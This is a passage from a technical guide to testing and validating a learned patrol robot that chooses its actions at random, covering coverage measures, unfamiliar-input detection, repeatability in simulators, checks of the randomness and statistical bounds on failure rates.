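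The validator can handle the random choice by making the action a thirteenth parameter and forcing each of its four values through a test hook. This adds 240 value pairs and 6,600 value triples, bringing the totals to 1,890 and 34,100. Forcing an action shows what happens after it, but not how often the policy would choose it.

Evidence on autonomous systems is limited and mixed. Klück and colleagues (2023) compared test methods on automated driving systems. Tests covering every combination of values for any three parameters found every type of fault on their list, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment. However, finding one fault of each type is easier than finding every fault, and the results may not apply to robots that learn, because an automated driving system need not be a learned policy.

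*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tried pairs, triples and quadruples on a learned object detector and concluded that such tests will never reproduce the developer's quality figures. One simple experiment is too little evidence for "never", but we should expect a mismatch because a covering array ignores how often conditions occur. Suppose the patrol robot fails in 30% of foggy encounters and 1% of others. If fog makes up 2% of encounters, the true failure rate is about 1.6%. In a covering array where a fifth of the tests are foggy, the robot would fail 6.8% of all tests. A validator who wants a failure rate has to reweight the results by frequency and calculate the statistical bound on that rate separately.

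In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024), Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues make a limited claim for learned systems, that concepts from combinatorial testing "can add confidence". Slides by Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop list empirical studies as still planned. Until such studies exist, the six-parameter limit is a finding about conventional software, and a covering array for the patrol robot is a low-effort way to avoid obvious gaps.

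### Coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the program their tests execute. That measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

(number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons).

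Researchers hoped that a neuron no test had activated would point to untested behaviour, as an unexecuted line of code does. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure is not always trivial to satisfy. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly 100% of the neurons, and observes that unusual behaviour remains to be found after that. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activations give 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

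Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether higher coverage makes for better tests. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images. They used standard attack algorithms, which look for small changes to an image that cause the network to make a mistake, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. Of 64 results on finding defects, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation with neuron coverage, while 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 negative correlations out of 64. They stress that they measured correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against generating tests to maximise it.

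*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also correlated several coverage measures with the number of faults found, and concluded that the measures are not a good indicator of fault detection. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier coverage-driven tests probably found faults because their makers were searching for adversarial inputs, not because coverage was high. The strongest evidence in favor of coverage-driven testing comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022). They confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than attacks that follow the network's gradients, but training on those attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had uncovered, so the two methods may find different defects.

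Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) studied two small networks that had learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The network that activated more of its neurons in training (95% against 86%) succeeded in 42% of its test attempts, against 77% for the other. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 in one network and −0.56 in the other. This preliminary study of one toy problem tested whether coverage goes with good driving, not whether high-coverage tests find failures.

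Later measures record more than whether a neuron is on. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed Neural Coverage, which adds up how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two tests.

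Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues also object more generally that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. A suite of only extreme cases may find many faults while covering little ordinary behaviour.

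The patrol robot's random draw happens outside the network, so at the moment of choice the neurons have the same outputs whether the robot waits or turns back. A test suite could therefore reach full neuron coverage without a single run in which the robot turned back.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

However well a validator divides the site, some encounters will be new. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, expect learned systems to meet states in operation that they have never experienced. They warn that accuracy on a test set can give false confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble past data. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a figure for how often new types of encounter will turn up.

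Suppose the patrol robot has logged 2,000 encounters, sorted into types by their parameter values, and 40 types occur exactly once. We can estimate the share of future encounters that will be of types not yet in the log by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of encounters, which gives 40 / 2,000, or about 2%. This works because if we remove each encounter from the log in turn, its type is missing from the other 1,999 in exactly 40 cases. So 2% of the encounters would have been new to a robot that had seen all the others.

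A type with probability p turns up exactly once in N independent encounters with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Summing over all types gives the expected number of types seen exactly once, and dividing by N gives Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is the probability that an encounter is of a type absent from N − 1 others. The target is the same probability for N others, so the estimate is biased, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks as 1/N.

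Chance variation is a bigger concern than bias. *NOVA* (2026) gives general error bounds of order 1/√N, which for 2,000 encounters is about 2.2 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* shows that no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below 0.25/N for every possible distribution. For this log, that corresponds to a typical error of about 1.1 points. The 2% is therefore rough but still useful. It implies a 33% chance of meeting at least one new type on a round with 20 encounters. The robot may handle many new types well, so the 2% is not a failure rate.

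The estimate assumes that encounters are independent. If the robot passes the same stalled van four times, the log may record one occasion as four encounters, so a type that should count as seen once does not. Suppose the 2,000 entries come from only 1,000 separate occasions, and 60 types each occurred on just one occasion. Counting by occasion then gives 6%, three times the original estimate. Pal and colleagues have a version of this problem in data from body-worn motion sensors. They cut the data into five-second windows starting every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data.

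The estimate also depends on conditions staying the same. A log from July contains no snow, and the number of types seen once in July cannot be used to estimate how often new types will appear in January. A new delivery company can change the traffic overnight, and a retrained policy can take the robot into situations the old one avoided. Intruders are a greater problem because they can deliberately choose situations the robot has not met.

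The third assumption is that the validator has classified inputs sensibly. With only three types (person, vehicle and other), each would occur hundreds of times and the estimate would be zero. If every distinct camera image were its own type, nearly every type would occur only once and the estimate would be close to 100%. The validator should therefore fix the types before counting and base them on differences that matter to the requirement.

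Seeing a type once is also weak evidence that the robot can handle it, so Pal and colleagues ask what share of encounters belongs to types with fewer than some minimum number of examples. When they divided the motion data very finely, about 95% of encounters belonged to types with fewer than five examples. This figure depends on how finely the data is divided. They also calculated it from observed frequencies, which treat unseen types as having zero probability, so it leaves out the probability that Good-Turing is meant to estimate.

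### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The Good-Turing estimate gives a share of encounters but doesn't identify them. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, also known as an out-of-distribution detector, gives each new input a score for how unlike the training data it is. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The network turns an image into a list of numbers z, and the training images have an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how those numbers vary together. The squared distance is

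(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The distance measures differences relative to normal variation. If brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units, a difference of 20 is two standard deviations, but the same difference is ten standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 2 units. An alarm goes off when the distance exceeds a threshold.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measured how well such detectors warn of failure in the vision-language-action model π0.5. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. A coin toss scores 0.5. Five detectors scored between 0.535 and 0.642 on tasks they had seen and between 0.551 and 0.704 on new ones. On a real robot, the Mahalanobis detector did somewhat better:

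| Task | Balanced accuracy, seen → unseen | Average of the two error rates, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.683 → 0.681 | 31.7% → 31.9% |
| Kitchen | 0.779 → 0.630 | 22.1% → 37.0% |

These are error rates for predicting failure, and a robot can fail on a familiar input or succeed on an unfamiliar one. They would still be a serious problem for the patrol robot. If it failed in 2% of runs and the detector correctly classified 68% of both failures and successes, 1,000 runs would produce about 14 correct alarms, 6 missed failures and 314 false alarms.

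Combining signals can help predict failures. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the robot's generated actions also have high entropy. It predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either signal is high catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but causes many more false alarms. The paper suggests this version for robots whose failures could endanger people.

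The patrol robot complicates both versions because its operator requires high entropy at open junctions. The detector would have to compare the entropy with the intended mix for that situation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a related problem with policies that generate their actions at random, which is that failures are harder to detect when actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks for erratic behaviour over time. A validator would have to check that such a monitor doesn't flag a deliberate change of direction as an error.

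The run-time limiter handles the robot's response to an alarm, but the validator can also run the detector on old logs. If many alarms come from wet ground under floodlights, the description probably needs a parameter for reflections. This method will miss some gaps. For example, a detector that uses the policy's own camera features may confuse a guard in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge with an empty junction, one of the most familiar scenes on the site, and raise no alarm.

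## Repeating a test and checking the random choice

The patrol robot may pass a scenario on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Its random choice of action may be the reason, but the simulator may also have behaved differently, the camera images may have been noisier, a tester may have parked the van half a metre further left, or a developer may have loaded a newly trained network. The validator has to tell these causes apart because each requires a different response.

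### Where the variation comes from

The basic method is to vary one source while holding the others still:

| Source | How to hold it fixed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's draw | fix the seed, or feed in recorded draws | repeat with fresh draws and nothing else changed |
| The simulator | fixed time steps, seeded traffic, a lightly loaded computer | rerun with every seed fixed and compare |
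| Sensor noise | feed in recorded images | record a still scene many times |
| The physical reset | floor marks, fixed lamps, a full battery | reset and repeat with the same draws |
| The training seed | test one saved network | train several networks on the same data |

To measure the effect of sensor noise, the validator can park the patrol robot at a quiet junction, record 1,000 images of the unchanging scene and compute the action probabilities for each. If the probability of passing left stays between 0.49 and 0.51, the noise hardly matters there. If it swings between 0.2 and 0.8, the route depends on camera noise as well as on the intended random draw.

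When a test scenario changes, a fixed seed keeps the policy's random draws the same only if nothing else uses the same generator. Suppose the simulator and the policy share one, and adding a cyclist makes the simulator draw one extra number. The policy then gets a different number at every later junction, and the tester may blame the cyclist for a route change caused only by the different numbers. Using separate generators for the policy, the traffic and the sensor noise avoids this.

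The training seed determines, among other things, the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. It matters when a developer retrains, because the same data with a different seed can produce a noticeably different robot. It can't be the reason that one saved network passes a test one day and fails it the next.

### Simulators that give different results for identical settings

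In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin distinguish variation that a simulator's makers intended from variation they didn't. For example, a simulated laser scanner may drop weak readings at random, as real ones do, and a seed can control this intended variation. Unintended variation comes from bugs or from the video-game engine a simulator runs on, and a seed can't control it.

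Researchers reran 220 short driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, without changing the scenario or the driving system. The verdict differed between reruns in 43.6% of them. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. Because repeatability can vary this much between set-ups, a tester has to measure it for the one in use. The figures aren't a fair comparison of the two simulators, since the CARLA scenarios were richer and each simulator ran a different driving system.

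*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) defines a test as hard flaky if its pass or fail verdict changes on rerun, and soft flaky if only its score varies. Across five set-ups in the CARLA and BeamNG simulators, between 1% and 74% of tests were hard flaky. In one scenario, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next. In another, the car left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

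A tester might discard the crash into the building as a simulator fault, but both bicycle runs look realistic, so both have to count. Amini and colleagues also found that repeating each test and keeping its worst score revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once. Keeping the worst score helps find failures, but it overstates how often they happen, because a scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

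*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists several reasons why repeated runs of a wheeled robot in the simulator Gazebo can differ: the physics engine, rounding in arithmetic, the order in which the computer handles events, the time the neural network takes, and delays in messages between programs. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which can then alter the rest of the run, as a slight wheel slip does on a real robot.

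*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identifies computer load and collisions between simulated road users as key contributors to variation in results from the CARLA simulator, and recommends monitoring both. Running twenty simulations at once on one machine to save time may therefore add to this variation.

A perfectly repeatable simulator can still be wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a car that stays in its lane in one simulator and leaves it in two others. Combining the results of several simulators can reduce the influence of any one simulator's faults, but a majority vote would give the wrong result if only the outvoted simulator modelled wet ground properly.

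### How far the policy's own noise moves a success rate

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, isolated the effect of the policy's random draw. They tested GR00T-N1.5, a vision-language-action model that generates movements from random noise, on a simulated kitchen task of moving an object from a cabinet to the counter. They kept five scenes fixed and gave the model fresh noise in every run. They repeated the whole experiment ten times for each of two checkpoints, copies of the network saved after 20 and 80 passes through the training data.

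The last column below gives the standard deviation we would expect if every run were an independent draw with the same success rate p. For n runs, this is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Checkpoint | Runs per repeat | Mean success | Lowest to highest | Observed standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | 50 | 38.2% | 34% to 42% | 2.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 20 passes | 500 | 38.4% | 37% to 39.6% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
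| 80 passes | 50 | 20.6% | 12% to 28% | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 80 passes | 500 | 21.2% | 19.6% to 22.6% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that running more trials does reduce the noise from randomness, although they conclude that the randomness "cannot be fully tamed by just increasing the number of trials". Ten times as many runs should shrink the standard deviation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and for the later checkpoint it shrank by a factor of 4.8. A standard deviation from ten repeats is only a rough estimate, but nothing here points to noise that more runs fail to reduce. The claim is true only in the sense that a finite number of runs always leaves some uncertainty.

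The observed spread is smaller than the binomial figure, most clearly for the earlier checkpoint, probably because the five scenes are not equally hard. A policy that succeeded 96% of the time in two scenes and never in the other three would average about 38%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points at 50 runs. The binomial formula gives 6.9 points because it uses the same success probability for every run. A validator should therefore report results scene by scene, since a patrol robot that always fails at one junction needs a different repair from one that sometimes fails at all of them.

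The experiment does support the paper's other warning about small claimed improvements. With 50 runs, the same network scored 12% in one repeat and 28% in another, so a developer who tried ten seeds and published the best would report a score about 7 points above the average without improving the network. For their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues fixed the noise and did not tune the seed. That makes a result reproducible, but it still depends on one set of random draws. They also applied McNemar's test, which compares two policies on the same trials, counting only those where one succeeded and the other failed.

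### The same network twice on a real arm

Repeating a test on real hardware also requires physically resetting the scene. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. Before each run, the operator put the green ball and two red ones back by hand in one of ten fixed layouts.

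In tests that ended in October 2026, each of twelve pairs of test blocks ran the same saved network through all ten layouts twice. The two scores differed by an average of 2.0 successes out of ten. This is close to what chance would produce, since the counts of heads from two sets of ten coin tosses differ by about 1.8 on average. Of the 120 repeated layouts, 40 changed outcome between runs, compared with about 44 expected if each run had succeeded independently at the pair's average rate. A layout's first result only weakly predicted its second. In the ten pairs with any success, the second run succeeded in 39 of the 56 cases where the first had succeeded and in 23 of the 44 where it had failed.

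These retests don't separate the policy's noise from variation caused by the hand reset, the light and the motors. One of the four policies, ACT, makes no random draw once trained, according to Cowling's companion paper, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026). Repeating ACT's tests would have isolated the physical variation, but the main comparison tested each ACT network only once.

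The training seed visibly affected one policy, SmolVLA. Four networks trained on the same 50 demonstrations succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of ten. If all four shared one success rate, the variance of these counts would be about 2.5, but it was 8.25. Cowling tried five data sizes, and this one gave the most uneven results, so it overstates the typical difference.

The networks differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all. With the four SmolVLA networks trained on 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten runs. Cowling also measured the networks' errors on demonstrations kept out of training, and these differed by only about 1%. This test could not have revealed the problem, because the person in the demonstrations always moved.

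Changes in the robot or its surroundings between test days can look like a difference between policies. One network scored 7 out of 10 and then 2 out of 10 six days later. Chance alone could explain that gap, because Cowling estimates that two sets of ten must differ by about six successes to be distinguishable. Running the versions in shuffled order, as Cowling did within the ACT tests, keeps fading light or worn parts from lowering only one version's scores.

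### What to log so that a run can be replayed

For each run of the patrol robot, the log should identify the software build, the network's weights, the scenario and every seed. For each decision, it should include the sensor readings with their arrival times, the action probabilities, the random number and the resulting action. On the real site, it is also worth recording the light level, the battery charge and a photograph of the starting layout. In simulation, it is also worth recording the load on the computer.

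The random number shows how close the robot came to choosing a different action. Suppose the robot draws a number u between 0 and 1. It passes left if u is below 0.50, passes right if u is at least 0.50 but below 0.80, waits if u is at least 0.80 but below 0.95, and otherwise turns back. If u is 0.4999, a tiny change in the image can lower the probability of passing left to 0.4998 and send the robot right instead. A tester who has only the seed would see that the route changed but not why.

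With a full log, the tester can feed the recorded readings and random numbers back into the policy and check that it makes the same choices. If a choice differs and wasn't a near tie, the software or the log probably contains an error. Replay can't show what would have happened if the robot had waited, because the recorded forklift won't react. To find out, the tester has to recreate the scene in a simulator and continue from the moment of choice.

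Researchers can also use logs to correct human mistakes. Cowling compared the operator's score sheet with the camera and joint recordings and changed 27 of 1,340 results. In ten of these, the operator had swapped neighbouring rows or entered them one line off.

Long runs are still hard to reproduce. Valle and colleagues adapt delta debugging, a method that repeatedly cuts pieces out of a failing test, reruns what is left and keeps the smallest version that still fails. A single rerun is weak evidence when the system is random, so they repeat the shortened tests and compare the failures statistically. They tried this on the wheeled robot and on a lift-dispatching program that searches at random inside a deterministic simulator. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

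For example, if the patrol robot can fail at the twentieth junction only after turning back at the nineteenth, most full rounds will never reach that failure. A test that starts just after the turn will fail far more often. This higher failure rate helps the developer find the fault, but it isn't the failure rate on patrol.

### Checking the mix

Suppose a tester records 500 of the patrol robot's choices at open junctions, where the intended mix is 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from the intended ones. For each action, we square the difference between the observed and expected counts and divide by the expected count:

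| Action | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass left | 250 | 290 | 6.4 |
| pass right | 150 | 135 | 1.5 |
| wait | 75 | 60 | 3.0 |
| turn back | 25 | 15 | 4.0 |

The total is 14.9. If the robot followed the intended mix exactly, the total would exceed 7.81 in 5% of such samples and 14.9 in about 0.2%, so the tester can be fairly sure that the mix has changed.

That doesn't yet show that the robot breaks its requirement, which lets each probability differ from the intended one by up to 0.05. The robot passed left in 290 of 500 choices, but a robot whose true probability was 0.55, which is still permitted, would pass left at least that often in about one sample in ten. With 100,000 choices, the chi-square test would almost certainly flag even a harmless shift of one percentage point from right to left. The tester should therefore compute a confidence interval for each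 action and compare it with the permitted range.

The tester can often check the probabilities directly. A policy that picks from a list of actions computes their probabilities before it draws, so the tester can read them from the log and check that they are within tolerance, without any sampling error. The tester then needs the draws only to check that the robot follows those probabilities. Policies that turn noise directly into a movement have no such list, so the tester has to sort many movements into types and count how many fall into each.

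The tester also has to check each kind of junction separately. A robot that always passes left at the north gate and always right at the south gate could show an acceptable mix of left and right overall, even though its choice at each gate is completely predictable.

### Why correct shares can still be predictable

Suppose the robot repeats a fixed list of 20 actions, with ten lefts, six rights, three waits and one turn back. After 500 junctions, its counts are exactly 250, 150, 75 and 25, and its chi-square is zero. An intruder who has watched one full cycle can predict every later action. A score of zero should make the tester suspicious, since a robot that really chose at random would score below about 0.22 in only 2.5% of samples.

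To look for patterns, the tester can count which action follows which. If the choices are independent, the action after a left has the same probabilities as the action after a right. The tester puts the 499 consecutive pairs into a four-by-four table, where the expected count in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 499. Chi-square for this table has a 5% critical value of 16.92. However, the robot should turn back twice in a row only about once in 500 pairs, which is too rare for the standard formula. It is safer to shuffle the recorded sequence several thousand times and see how often a shuffled version has a chi-square at least as high as the original's.

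To detect longer cycles, a tester has to compare actions that are further apart. Two independent choices from this mix agree 36.5% of the time, so among actions 20 junctions apart, the share that agree should usually be between about 32% and 41%. With the fixed list, all of them agree. The tester should expect about one false alarm for every 20 gaps tested at the 5% level.

At a real junction, a queue of lorries may give the robot good reason to wait several times in a row, which makes it harder to check the random choice from the robot's actions. The logged random numbers avoid this problem because they should be independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever was in the junction.

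No statistical test can prove that an opponent cannot predict the numbers. Suppose the robot seeds its generator every evening with the time of day in whole seconds. The output may pass every test above, but there are only 86,400 possible seeds, and an intruder with a copy of the software could try them all on a laptop. Each choice reveals about 1.65 bits on average, so an intruder who can also reconstruct what the robot sensed could narrow the seeds to roughly one after watching only about ten choices.

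NIST's guidance on random bit generation, the SP 800-90 series, covers where the bits come from as well as their statistics. Under this guidance, designers start with a noise source, such as electronic noise, and estimate its min-entropy, a measure based on how often an attacker's best guess would be right. The source must run health tests while in use, for example to detect if it is stuck on one value. The generator fed by this source must start with enough entropy and keep its internal state secret. Someone who later reads that state must not be able to work out earlier outputs.

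NIST wrote this guidance for cryptography, and a site that needs protection only from casual trespassers may not need to follow all of it. But many simulation tools use a generator called the Mersenne Twister, which is unsuitable against a serious opponent because anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs can compute all the later ones.

### Forcing the rare action

Suppose turning back, the patrol robot's 5% action, causes a failure in only 1 scenario in 1,000, and the other actions are harmless. If each run has one decision in a newly drawn scenario, a run reveals the failure with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs a number of runs n such that

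(1 − 1/20,000)^n = 0.05,

which gives about 60,000. If a test hook makes the robot turn back every time, the probability rises to 1 in 1,000 and about 3,000 runs are enough.

Forcing the robot's choices helps even more when testing sequences. Two turns back in a row may be dangerous, but the robot chooses them in only one of every 400 pairs of junctions, while a tester can force them every time. A round of 20 encounters has too many possible sequences to test them all, but forcing a single turn back, at a different encounter in each test, takes only 20 tests per scenario.

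The failure rate under forcing differs from the failure rate on patrol. If the policy gives turning back a probability of 5% in the dangerous scenarios, the patrol robot fails at 1 decision in 20,000. If the policy detects the danger and lowers that probability to 0.1%, the robot fails at 1 in a million. The log should record the probability that the policy gave to each forced action, so that the tester can weight the failures by it, which is a simple case of importance sampling.

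The test hook must replace only the random draw. If the policy keeps a record of its past actions and the hook makes the robot turn back instead of passing left, the record must show that it turned back. Otherwise the policy will continue as if the robot had passed left, and the test will show behaviour that never occurs on patrol. If a policy generates movements from noise, the tester can save the noise that produced a rare movement and use it again, but the same noise may produce a different movement in another scene.

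### Replay for testers, secrecy from intruders

Testers want to reproduce the robot's random choices, and the operator wants to keep intruders from predicting them. Both are possible because testers need the random numbers after the patrol, whereas an intruder would need them before or during it.

In the laboratory, the patrol robot can run with known seeds. On site, it can take a fresh secret seed from a hardware noise source at the start of each patrol and log an encrypted copy. With public-key encryption, the robot carries only the key that encrypts the record, and the validator keeps the decryption key elsewhere. A thief who steals the robot then can't decrypt the seeds of past patrols, and decrypting an old record reveals nothing about future draws as long as each new seed is independent of the earlier ones. If the robot is stolen during a patrol, the thief may still find the generator's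 current state in its memory. If other robots share that generator, the operator has to reseed them at once.

The test hook is the more serious weakness, because anyone who could reach it on site could command the robot to turn back. Removing the hook from the software before deployment would leave the robot running a build that nobody has tested. A physical switch inside the locked casing can disable the hook without changing the tested software. The validator can then try to force an action on the deployed robot and confirm that nothing happens.

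## Deciding how many runs are enough

A tester who can repeat the patrol robot's runs and force its rare actions still has to decide when to stop. That decision depends on what the tester wants to claim. The simplest claim comes from a record with no failures.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the patrol robot fails in a share p of its encounters, and the tester runs n encounters drawn independently from the mix that occurs on the site. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 2,995, this is just under 5%. So if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a tester would see such a long clean record at most once in 20 attempts. A tester who does see one can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, the bound after n clean runs is

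1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The upper bound on a robot's failure rate falls slowly as failure-free runs accumulate. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives a 95% confidence bound of 13.9% after 20 such runs and 5.8% after 50. Many hardware experiments include no more than 50 runs.

The 95% means that someone who uses this method on many robots will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases. It is not the probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below the bound. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses 30% of failures, 2,995 runs with none recorded support a bound of 0.1% / 0.7, or about 0.14%. The bound applies only to the mix of encounters that the tester drew from.

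### Allowing for some failures

If k of the n runs fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound. When k = 0, it reduces to the formula for no failures.

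| Failures | Upper bound after 3,000 runs | Runs needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.26% | about 7,750 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,510 |

If a robot's true failure rate is 0.1%, a test will almost never show that the rate is below 0.1%, however long the test is. Even a robot that fails in 0.05% of runs, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. A tester who expects a few failures should plan a longer test that allows for them.

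Reports often give a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. With three failures in 3,000 runs, it extends from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided limit of 0.26%. Gao and colleagues point out that the usual shortcut, adding and subtracting about two standard errors, is unreliable when the rate is near 0 or 1. If a robot has no failures in 20 runs, the shortcut gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the robot is certain never to fail.

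### Fresh scenarios or more repeats

A test of 3,000 runs can cover 3,000 different scenarios once each or 100 scenarios 30 times each. The second plan is usually faster, because placing vans and dummies for a new scenario takes longer than repeating a run. But if every run passes, the first plan supports a failure rate below about 0.1%, while the second guarantees only a rate below about 3%.

Let f be the robot's failure probability in one scenario. It passes 30 repeats of that scenario with probability (1 − f)^30, which is at most 1 − f. The chance that it passes all 30 repeats of a randomly drawn scenario is therefore at most 1 − p, where p is its failure rate averaged over all the scenarios on the site. The chance that it does so for 100 randomly drawn scenarios is at most (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p = 2.95%. This bound does not depend on the number of repeats because, in the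 worst case, the robot always fails in 2.95% of scenarios and never in the others, so running the same scenario again gives no new information.

The second plan can support a stronger claim if the tester knows how failures arise. Suppose the tester has good evidence that the patrol robot fails only when it turns back, which it does 5% of the time, and that turning back is dangerous only in certain scenarios. Thirty repeats of a dangerous scenario then have a 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, chance of exposing it. Seeing no failures across the 100 scenarios limits the share of dangerous ones to about 3.8%, and the overall failure rate to 5% of that, or 0.19%. This limit is far lower than 3%, but it depends on the assumption about turning back.

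Encounters within one round of the site aren't independent either, since fog or a badly lit gate may affect all of them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a robot does one factory job after another without a reset, treats the whole run as the unit of evidence because each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind. If the patrol robot completes 150 rounds of 20 encounters each without a failure, it has 3,000 clean encounters, but the 150 rounds show only that fewer than about 2% of rounds contain a failure.

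The loss is usually smaller when estimating an average rate. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two encounters in the same round, then N encounters in rounds of m give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1 and rounds of 20, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones.

### When repeats are worth their cost

Repeats are necessary when the question is about a particular scenario. In the forklift scenario, where the patrol robot fails 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

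In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated indoor robot 20 times in each of 5,480 scenarios, which varied in map, route, obstacles and sensor noise. About a third of the failures came from scenarios in which the robot failed every time. Such a failure is easy to reproduce and probably has a fixed cause, such as a doorway too narrow for the planner. The other failures came from scenarios that the robot sometimes passed, so a single run might have missed the problem. Even 20 runs are too few for the forklift, because they would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs about 36% of the time.

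A tester who wants a stable average score can concentrate repeats on the tasks whose results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 models controlling robots, does this for the 23 of its 42 tasks whose scores varied most between rounds. The overall score varied less under this plan, with 111 runs, than when every task ran three times, for a total of 126. Repeated tasks got no extra weight, so the hard or erratic ones did not dominate the score.

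The best number of repeats also depends on cost. If a new scenario takes c minutes to set up and each run takes r minutes, the average is most precise for a given amount of time when the number of repeats per scenario is about

√((c / r) × (variance within scenarios / variance between scenarios)).

If setting up a scenario takes 30 minutes, each run takes 2, and the variance in results within scenarios is nine times the variance between them, this gives about 12 repeats per scenario. That is sensible for estimating an average score, but new scenarios are a better use of the time if the goal is a guarantee against failures that may all lie in a few scenarios.

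### Stopping when the evidence is strong

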